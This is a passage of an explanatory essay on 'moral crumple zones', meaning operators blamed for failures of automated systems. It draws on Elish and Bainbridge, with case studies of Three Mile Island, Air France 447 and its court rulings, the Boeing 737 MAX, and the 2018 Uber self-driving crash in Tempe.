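# Moral Crumple Zones and Nominal Human Responsibility for AI-Shaped Decisions

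## What a moral crumple zone is

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over what it did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea in the mid-2010s, after studying how American courts and newspapers treated the pilots of highly automated aircraft. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken it up, largely because so many AI systems come with a "human in the loop", a person who must monitor, approve or be able to stop what the system does.

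Suppose a clerk in a benefits office reviews payments that an AI system has flagged as fraudulent. The screen shows a name, an amount and a recommendation to stop the payment, but not the reasons for it. Office rules require the clerk's approval before a payment is stopped. The clerk can refuse only by filing a written reason, but the screen gives no information on which to base one. After some months, the system confuses two people with the same name. The clerk approves the recommendation, and a family that did nothing wrong loses its home. The office announces that a member of staff approved the decision, and dismisses the clerk.

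Causing the harm, being able to prevent it and having to answer for it are separate things that are easy to confuse. The clerk helped to cause the harm, because the payment would have continued without the approval. So did the developer, meaning the organisation that built the system, and the deployer, the office that put it to use. Effective control is the practical ability to notice that something is wrong and prevent the harm. The clerk had hardly any, because the mistaken recommendation looked exactly like the sound ones. The office settled who had to answer for the harm when it chose whom to dismiss. The clerk's responsibility was nominal, meaning that the clerk was formally answerable for a decision without having the means to change it.

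Accounts of moral responsibility usually set two conditions: the person's actions must have caused or contributed to the outcome (the causal condition), and the person must have understood enough of the situation (the epistemic condition). *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies both to someone overseeing a delivery drone. To be responsible for a crash, the overseer must have contributed to it and must also understand why the drone crashed and what could have prevented it. The clerk meets the causal condition but not the epistemic one. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that philosophers disagree about what else responsibility requires, such as free will, but failing the epistemic condition is enough to clear the clerk.

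Some philosophers distinguish being responsible from being held responsible, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts this distinction. In a moral crumple zone, other people hold someone responsible who is not responsible, or who is far less responsible than they are held to be.

### Elish's definition

Elish and her colleague Tim Hwang used the phrase in a 2015 article for the news site Quartz. Elish presented a paper on it at the We Robot law conference in April 2016. The full version, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), describes how responsibility for an action is misattributed to a person who had limited control over the behaviour of an automated or autonomous system.

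The metaphor comes from a car's crumple zone, the part of the body that folds in a collision to absorb the impact. In an automated system, the nearest person can absorb the moral and legal blame, "accidentally or intentionally", as Elish puts it. But while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the human's expense, by making the operator rather than the machine seem to be the part that failed.

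Elish insists that a moral crumple zone is more than scapegoating. Ordinary scapegoating needs an accuser who picks a victim, but Elish argues that the way people build, certify and report on automated systems can steer blame towards the operator even if nobody intends it.

Autopilot certification is her clearest example. American guidance requires that a pilot be able to recover the aircraft from an autopilot malfunction if they start to correct it three seconds after recognising it. During manoeuvres and approach, the delay is one second. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported either figure. An autopilot that meets this requirement counts as having worked correctly. If the aircraft still crashes because a startled pilot misread the situation, the certification scheme has no category for a failure in the interaction between pilot and machine, so only the pilot can be said to have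 failed.

A related term, "liability sponge", comes from Elish and Hwang's study of aviation. It refers to a single operator who absorbs liability for actions that many people and machines shared. The term overlaps heavily with "moral crumple zone", and the Quartz article used the two almost as synonyms. The 2019 article instead uses "liability sponge" for the tendency of operators to attract liability. A moral crumple zone results when the structure of a system and the press coverage of an accident draw on that tendency to fill a gap in accountability.

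Elish says her article is about cultural perceptions of blame, chiefly American ones, and not theories of legal liability. Her evidence is mostly news coverage and official reports on a few well-known accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in 2018. Because she chose these cases to illustrate the pattern, they can show that it occurs but not how often. She cares about perceptions because they can enter formal proceedings through press accounts and accident reports, and because people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights.

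### The autopilot cases and Nissenbaum's barriers

The idea came from a puzzle about aviation liability. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) reasoned that as autopilots did more of the flying, courts should have shifted more liability to their designers, but found that this mostly had not happened. A federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld that rule. The pilot, and in most cases the airline through the pilot, is responsible for the flight whether the pilot uses the autopilot, leaves it off, uses it wrongly or acts on faulty information from it.

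The individual cases support the thesis unevenly. In *Klein v. United States* a small aircraft crashed while trying to land in the turbulent wake of a large jet. The plaintiff blamed air traffic control, but the court blamed the pilot, who had not switched on an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. The pilot could have used it, so the ruling shows the court's respect for automation more than any gap between control and blame. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* an autopilot malfunction threw the aircraft into a violent manoeuvre and injured a passenger. A California appeal court put the burden on the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable, so the company faced liability rather than anyone in the cockpit.

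*Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* comes much closer to what Elish later described. An airliner had flown into a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally turned off the autopilot through an unguarded switch. The claim against the manufacturer, Bendix, failed because its manual warned of the danger. The court even treated the printed warning as a kind of guard. The ruling thus turned the manufacturer's decision about hardware into a matter of the crew's carelessness.

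Manufacturers sometimes lose in court. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*, an appeals court upheld a verdict against the aircraft's maker, based on evidence that the autopilot had been engaged and had malfunctioned at the point where it should have disengaged. But such evidence seldom survives a crash, and aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that successful suits against autopilot makers had become extremely rare.

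The other ancestor is a 1996 essay by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who warned that computers were eroding accountability and named four barriers to it. Cooper and colleagues explain them using the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily. The first barrier is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that nobody can trace the cause of a harm to any of them. The second is "bugs", which developers present as unavoidable, so they no longer look like anyone's fault. The third is using the computer as a scapegoat, because treating it as a moral actor hides the people who should answer for the harm. The last is ownership without liability, where software companies keep the rights to their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the damage.

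Nissenbaum's barriers explain why accountability goes missing. Elish says that her concept identifies the person who absorbs responsibility once this has happened, and does not try to explain why it happens. Nissenbaum's scapegoat barrier concerns people who blame the computer, whereas Elish worried about people who clear the computer and blame its operator. In both cases, people overlook the designers and managers.

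Nissenbaum and Elish both discuss the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Nissenbaum uses it to illustrate the problem of many hands, while Elish treats it as a counterexample, an automated system that failed without turning its operator into a moral crumple zone. When a technician quickly typed a certain wrong sequence, the machine released radiation but its display indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. The press blamed the computer, and Elish offers two explanations. First, the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had assigned fault to the manufacturer. Second, the technician could tell that something was wrong only from patients' reports of pain, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island knew that the plant was malfunctioning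 but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

If the second explanation is correct, the people most exposed to unfair blame are those with just enough control for an observer to imagine them stopping the accident, rather than those with the least control. In Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes*, Elish and Hwang argued that as long as responsibility must fall entirely on one side, a car's designers have an incentive to give the driver just enough control for a court to rule every crash the driver's fault. They presented this as a risk and did not show that any company had designed a car with that aim.

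### Operators and reviewers

The pilots, control-room staff and test drivers in Elish's main cases are operators, who supervise a machine as it runs. The clerk in the benefits office is a reviewer, who accepts or rejects a recommendation or a proposed action. An operator's hardest moment is the handoff, when the automated system returns control to a person, often in an emergency. A reviewer may never face an emergency, and instead receives a finished recommendation that looks like hundreds of earlier ones.

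A pilot takes over an aircraft that is already in trouble, but a reviewer's approval sets the harm in motion and usually leaves a record with a name and a date. The causal condition for blame therefore appears to be met from the start, and an investigator who looks no further will blame the reviewer more than the pilot. So the term "moral crumple zone" does not automatically extend from operators to reviewers. It fits a reviewer only when their lack of knowledge or real choice is serious enough to outweigh their having approved the decision.

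Recent papers extend the concept to people who are meant to check or approve an AI system's output. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that recommends a medicine the patient should not take. The nurse, whose job has become that of the human in the loop, is blamed for failing to catch the error. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses the use of robot swarms in emergencies, defines a moral crumple zone as a situation in which the person nearest the system absorbs the blame for wider failures, especially when human-in-the-loop requirements "amount to rubber-stamping".

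Reviewers typically work with advisory AI, which makes recommendations while a person makes the formal decision. Operators typically work with AI that acts directly. In practice, the two arrangements differ when the person does nothing. A recommendation has no effect unless someone accepts it, while a system that acts directly continues until someone stops it.

Many real arrangements fall in between. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes the operators of the Patriot missile system, who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. They formally made the final decision, but the system took a lack of response as consent. Tesla proposed in 2015 that drivers confirm each automated lane change by pressing the turn signal, which would have them review manoeuvres one at a time. Elish borrows from engineering research a scale with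 ten levels of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that makes every decision without human input. On such a scale, "advisory" covers several levels, and a system can move between those levels while its official description stays the same.

### A test for effective control

Job titles and the label "advisory" are therefore poor guides to how much control someone had. It is more useful to ask whether a particular person had the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome in a particular case of harm.

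Information means the person could tell that this case was going wrong, either from what was in view or from what they could have found with reasonable effort. A reviewer who could have opened the file but never did cannot use ignorance as an excuse. Time means a long enough interval to act between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Skill covers both training and practice. The Patriot operators were short of all three, since Cummings reports confusing and often incorrect displays and a lack of training, in addition to the ten-second limit.

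Authority is the hardest to judge from outside, because organisations often grant it only on paper. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that officials who bear responsibility need both discretion and reason to fear punishment, and that people in moral crumple zones have reason to fear punishment but lack discretion. They must also have the authority to choose an option that would have worked. Faas and colleagues warn against "pseudo-choices", where an interface gives the overseer something to select but no meaningful decision to make.

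A clear "no" to any one of these questions means the person lacks effective control. Someone with plenty of time and full authority, for example, still cannot stop an error that nobody could see. But most real answers will be matters of degree, and the blame a person deserves should vary with them.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for effective oversight, which requires causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power and epistemic access cover roughly the same ground as information, time, skill and authority. The four-part test leaves out fitting intentions, the will to do the job properly, because a reviewer who had every means of stopping a harm and did not bother is careless, not a moral crumple zone. Self-control is harder to place because it includes keeping one's attention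 on the task, and attention tends to fade when a machine almost always works, a decline known as automation complacency. Such a lapse may be the fault of the person or of the job, and the four-part test alone is not enough to determine which.

The clerk had enough time and probably enough skill, since anyone who saw both files could have spotted that they belonged to two people with the same name. The clerk's authority is doubtful, because every refusal needed a reason and the clerk had no means of giving one. The clerk also had none of the necessary information. If the office had supplied the files and let the clerk refuse freely, the same click would have been a decision the clerk could fairly be held responsible for.

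## How automation leaves the operator with the emergency

The clerk never had the means to catch the error. Pilots and control-room staff usually start with training, instruments and the authority to step in, but they lose much of the benefit because the machine works so well. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft.

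Bainbridge begins with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. The designer automates every task they know how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator watches the automation while it works and takes over when it doesn't. Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

### Taking over and keeping watch

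Bainbridge pointed to studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may handle it like a beginner. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether a swinging gauge means a fault in the plant or just a clumsy correction. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

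Operators also lose knowledge of the process when they stop running it by hand, because people remember what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Even a knowledgeable operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to take over suddenly must act on "minimum information".

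Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, though somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

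The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator. The operator therefore cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

She suggested that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or, failing that, practise on simulators. But nobody can program a simulator with an unforeseen fault. A plant that can shut down cheaply should do so automatically, but an aircraft in flight cannot shut down. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

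Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own. In one experiment from that period, people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller, which supports her point about monitoring. Barry Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the experiment in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017).

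The evidence on lost skills is more mixed. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft held up well, even among those who said they rarely practised. Mental skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, suffered more. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of where they are and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". This small sample suggests that Bainbridge was too pessimistic about pilots' manual skills, but right to worry about the understanding they need first when they take over from the automation.

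According to *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), higher levels of automation improve routine performance but make people much worse at monitoring for failures and reacting to them. The paper describes this trade-off with the "lumberjack analogy", in which taller trees fall harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, and adds that someone who relies on an agent from the start may never develop the expertise to take over from it.

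### Three Mile Island

Bainbridge wrote four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. According to Strauch, the finding of operator error had led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators from such systems. The details of the accident suggest that they drew the wrong lesson.

The reactor's primary water loop carried heat away from the core, and its secondary loop used that heat to make steam for the turbine. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers were trying to clear a clogged pipe and, in Elish's account, accidentally cut off the flow in the secondary loop. As planned, the automatic system shut down the reactor and the turbine, and within seconds it started the auxiliary water supply.

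Then a relief valve correctly opened to release pressure, but it jammed open and cooling water drained out. The auxiliary supply could not make up the loss because workers had left its valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. Elish writes that no control room indicator was linked to the position of those valves.

The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Surrounded by alarms, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining auxiliary pumps. This was a sensible response to a full tank, but their conclusion was wrong. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted.

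The plant's managers had made the operators' mistake more likely. The clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, but they had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it. They had also told workers to test valves and record the tests in a way that saved time and money.

Early coverage emphasized the operators' mistakes. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error. An Associated Press story on the nuclear regulator's report began with how operators had unintentionally made a small accident serious because they did not understand the state of the reactor. Only at the end did the story mention that control rooms were often badly designed for abnormal events.

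President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, took a wider view, describing systemic problems and recommending more attention to how people and machines interact. But near the start of its report, it also wrote that the equipment was "sufficiently good that, except for human failures," the accident would have been a minor incident. That may well be true, since the pumps would have kept running if the operators had left them alone. In saying so, however, the commission judged the equipment by its ability to cool the reactor and ignored its failure to inform the operators. The narrower story that the operators were to blame lasted. In a 1999 television documentary, a journalist still said that the plant would have saved itself if they had not intervened.

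### Air France Flight 447

Thirty years later, three pilots on a flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris had a similar problem and far less time. They were flying an Airbus A330, in which the pilot's stick sends commands to computers that move the control surfaces. In the usual mode, "normal law", the computers override any command that would make the aircraft stall. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is too steep for the wing to produce enough lift. When the computers lose reliable data, they switch to "alternate law", which lacks this protection.

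France's accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in a final report of July 2012. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The one at the controls was 32 years old and had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on that type of aircraft.

At 2:10:05 on 1 June 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The flight-control law changed from normal to alternate. The pilot flying took the controls and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within seconds. The other copilot saw that they had lost the speed readings and were climbing, and told him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds.

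At 2:10:51 the stall warning, which had sounded briefly at the start, came on continuously. The angle of attack was about 6 degrees. To recover from a stall, a pilot must lower the nose, but the pilot flying increased the thrust and raised the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16 degrees, then began to fall. When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was at 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees.

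The warning stopped within seconds of the captain's return, after sounding continuously for 54 seconds. Elish attributes this to an angle so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid. The BEA explains more specifically that the system discards angle readings whenever measured airspeed falls below 60 knots, and the warning cannot sound without them. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct move, the readings became valid and the warning started again. It stopped when he pulled back. On at least two occasions he appears to have reacted to the warning by raising the nose.

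The recording ends at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

Bainbridge's ironies appear throughout the BEA's findings. When the computers rejected the airspeed data, the crew saw a stream of messages about the consequences but none about the rejection itself. Neither copilot had trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Their few stall exercises took place at low altitude, and they were expecting the warning. The flight director, a pair of guiding bars on the display, disappeared and reappeared during the emergency and may have prompted the pilot to raise the nose.

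The crash fits Bainbridge's concern about people who never acquired a skill more closely than it fits her point about experts who lose one. The BEA found that training was missing, and nobody had measured the two copilots' skills before and after years of automation. Many writers still treat the crash as a case of lost skill. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (2022), for example, calls skill degradation a key factor and cites later industry guidance that pilots should regularly fly by hand.

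### How much the pilots could have done

The pilots did make serious mistakes. The BEA found that inappropriate control inputs took the aircraft out of its safe range in less than a minute. The copilots recognised that they had lost their speed readings, but did not call for the procedure for that failure, and neither mentioned the stall warning during the 54 seconds it sounded. The corrections the second copilot called out were imprecise, but would have been enough in the short term if his colleague had followed them fully. Elish herself writes that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover from a fairly simple problem.

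Sources disagree about how long the crew had to recover the aircraft. Elish considers recovery theoretically easy while it was still above 30,000 feet. The BEA thought it was "doubtless already too late" by the time the captain returned, which would have given the crew about 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The French appeal court later relied on experts who said the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, its altitude when he returned.

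Pilots in earlier incidents where cruising aircraft lost their airspeed readings had also tended to dismiss a stall warning as false. The BEA concluded that another crew might well fail to react to a first, brief warning, as the crew of Flight 447 did. When many trained people respond in the same way, their training and instruments are probably the reason. This excuses the crew's response in the first few seconds more than the sustained climb and the minute that followed, for which the BEA offered no such comparison.

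Elish says in a footnote that highly automated systems have made air travel significantly safer overall, so the crash does not show that airlines should automate less. Automation can make passengers safer on average and still leave pilots badly prepared for the accidents that remain.

### Certification and the pilot in command

Elish's argument about autopilot certification fits Flight 447 closely. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, the autopilot disconnected and an alarm sounded, both as designed. The failure was in the interaction between the aircraft and two startled pilots. Certification does not cover that interaction, so only the pilots appeared to have failed.

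The BEA also found that certification assumes a crew of ordinary ability with suitable training, but there was no defined method for checking whether a training programme was suitable. The official case for the aircraft's safety therefore depended on a human response that regulators could not verify.

But not everyone who examines a crash has to follow certification categories. The BEA listed the cockpit display, the training and the handling of earlier incidents among the factors that explained the accident. Elish partly objects that American news outlets reduced this report to pilots who had lost "cognitive control" and didn't mention the probes until the second half of the story. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace that model of probe, and the first aircraft received new probes on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

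14 CFR 91.3, the US regulation that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, has kept the same wording for decades while autopilots have taken over most of the flying. Elish objects that control has spread across people and machines while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. The rule has a good reason, since someone in the cockpit must have final authority in an emergency, but that authority does not give the pilot the information or skill needed to make the right decisions.

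The flight of a French airliner over the Atlantic, which the rule did not govern, shows how little a formal title can reveal about control. The captain was out of the cockpit at the handoff. He had only implicitly designated one copilot as his relief, and leadership soon passed to the other without anyone saying so.

### The criminal case in France

The pilots died in the crash, and French prosecutors pursued Airbus and Air France. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) chronology, investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but the appeal court sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023 a criminal court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter.

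That court did find negligence. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reports that the judge listed four negligent acts by Airbus and one by Air France. Airbus had failed to order replacements for the probes and to see the pattern in reports from several airlines. Air France had failed to remind its pilots of earlier incidents. But "a probable causal link" was not enough for a criminal conviction, and even the prosecutors had concluded at trial that they could not establish blame. The companies remained liable for damages under civil law.

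The public prosecutor's office appealed ten days later. After a second trial in late 2025, the appeal court convicted both companies on 21 May 2026 and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Its summary, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four faults by Airbus: its choice of cockpit messages, the lack of a stall recovery procedure, underestimating the danger of losing airspeed data, and slowness in informing airlines. The court faulted Air France for inadequate training and for not learning from its own crews' incidents in 2008 and 2009. It rejected outright the companies' argument that the pilots' mistakes alone caused the crash.

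The BEA's 2012 report already contained much of this. It had criticised the display and the training, and questioned the assumptions behind classing the failure as "major" rather than something worse. The two courts agreed that both companies had been negligent but disagreed about causation. The first court considered the causal link only probable, while the second considered it indirect but certain. Whether the companies or the dead pilots appeared to be at fault therefore depended more on how a court traced causes back from the cockpit than on new facts about what happened there.

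Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This wording is stronger than the court's own list of faults, in which each fault contributed indirectly to the deaths. The pilots' union, SNPL, took a more moderate view in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), saying that the accident resulted from many failures and could not be reduced to an isolated human error.

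The president of the victims' association said that the judgment had "rehabilitated" the pilots. But it came almost seventeen years after the crash and may not be final. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, and that analysts did not expect the ruling to change regulators' views of the accident. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the conviction contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal.

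### When blame reaches the manufacturer

The Therac-25, the radiation machine whose manufacturer took the blame for its overdoses, differed from these cases because a software error kept it from doing what its designers had intended. At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, individual parts failed, but the automation responded to those failures as designed. A software error gives investigators and plaintiffs something to blame other than the technician. Even so, people were slow to recognize the problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how overconfidence in the machine's design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators led people to ignore or discount the incidents.

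A manufacturer can be blamed even when its automation follows its specification, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added a subsystem that could push the aircraft's nose down by itself. It did so because of faulty sensor data in two fatal crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. After the first, Boeing pointed to an existing checklist that the pilots could have used, and some commentators questioned the crew's competence. Pilot error became a much harder explanation to defend after another airline's crew crashed in a similar way.

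Attention then moved to Boeing. *Unsafe at any AUC* attributes the disaster to business pressure, which led the company to suppress much of the safety work on the subsystem. Boeing had argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety. But the subsystem worked differently in the 737 MAX, and nobody had told the pilots about key differences. The authorities grounded the whole fleet for well over a year.

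Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before investigators have assigned fault. The 737 MAX case fits this at first, but it also suggests what can undo a moral crumple zone. A second crash made it less plausible that one crew was to blame, and the missing information gave the pilots a defence that was easy to understand. Flight 447 was also part of a pattern, but the earlier airspeed incidents had not ended in disaster, so few people outside the industry had reason to notice them.

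A moral crumple zone therefore seems most likely after a single, sudden accident in which the automation followed its specification, the operator made a visible mistake near the end, and the companies hold the evidence of earlier warnings. On Flight 447, the companies' control over that evidence weakened only as investigators and courts examined what Airbus and Air France had known before takeoff. A few famous accidents cannot establish how much each condition matters.

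## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits that pattern closely. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The software worked as Uber's engineers had designed it to, while a camera inside the car filmed the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looking down. Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, Vasquez survived, so prosecutors could charge her.

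The US National Transportation Safety Board had the car's sensor data, the video and Vasquez's streaming records. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline of the crash to a fraction of a second.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving system, which controlled the steering, speed and braking on routes Uber had mapped in advance. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at roughly 45 mph, or 66 feet per second. The distances in the table assume it kept up that speed, but it was slowing for a planned right turn, so they are upper bounds. The NTSB put the true distance at first detection at about 350 feet.

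| Seconds before impact | Distance at 45 mph | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 370 feet | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. Vasquez has just looked down. |
| 5.2 | 343 feet | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and treats her as stationary. |
| 3.9 | 257 feet | The software predicts a vehicle that will continue along the next lane. |
| 2.6 | 172 feet | The software reclassifies her as a bicycle. |
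| 1.5 | 99 feet | The software sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it. |
| 1.2 | 79 feet | The software predicts a bicycle in the car's path, judges a collision imminent and holds back braking for one second. |
| About 1 | 66 feet | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | 13 feet | An alert sounds, and the software begins a plan to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | 1 foot | Vasquez turns the wheel. |

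The software tracked Herzberg all along but kept getting her path wrong. It used an object's type and earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber had limited the software's braking to about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, though the car could reach about 0.9 on that road. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than the limit allowed, the software did nothing for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that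 could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the severity of the impact. The handoff to Vasquez therefore came a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

An operator watching the road would have had much longer to react. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 243 feet away and Herzberg was entering the next lane. The NTSB calculated that a full stop took 2.1 seconds, and that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and react. Vasquez's lawyers, Marci Kratter and Albert Morrison, subtracted 2.1 from 3.9 and argued that Vasquez would have had only 1.8 seconds to do so.

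Both calculations are too strict, because a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. Stopping from 44 mph at the braking force police measured takes about 70 feet. At 243 feet, the operator therefore had roughly two and a half seconds before having to brake. Even late or partial braking would have reduced the force of the impact and given Herzberg more time to get clear.

The darkness mattered less than the video suggested. After watching it, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that the collision would have been difficult to avoid "in any kind of mode". But investigators who visited the road at the same hour found visibility much better than in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. Because that officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, the test shows that Herzberg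 was visible but doesn't establish that an ordinary driver would have spotted her from that distance.

### What Uber had decided beforehand

The Volvo's built-in emergency braking system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with its braking system on. The car avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

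Volvo stood to benefit from that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed track with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had removed the technical obstacles by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system should take priority.

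Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while another sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging easier and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, which let the company run more cars. The change removed a second person who could watch the road and whose presence, the NTSB noted, reminded the driver to pay attention. The remaining operator also sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

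A camera filmed every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber could not say how often it checked them, and it usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it still caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

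These decisions would have mattered less if Uber had done more to keep its operators alert. It told them to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but nothing in the car checked whether they were looking at the road. They could drive for four and a half hours before a required break, although Bainbridge reported that people can keep an effective watch for only about half an hour.

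Automation complacency was already a well-known hazard, and the NTSB cites research on it from as early as 1982. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida involving a car with driver assistance, the NTSB had urged six manufacturers to build systems that detect when a driver stops paying attention. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had no safety division. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, but had no background in safety management.

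After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and fitted a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second pause and began testing at no more than 25 mph. These changes show that better protection was available, though it made testing slower and more expensive.

### What Vasquez was doing

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and Vasquez spent 34 percent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash and on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her streaming account played the television show *The Voice* for the whole trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

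Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, gave a different account in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*. They argued that she had two phones and was only listening to the show. They said the phone by her knee was her work phone, on which Uber required operators to follow a stream of messages from headquarters, and that her personal phone was playing the show on the passenger seat. They relied on the colour of the cases, since the phone she took out at the start of her shift was black and the one with the streaming app was gold.

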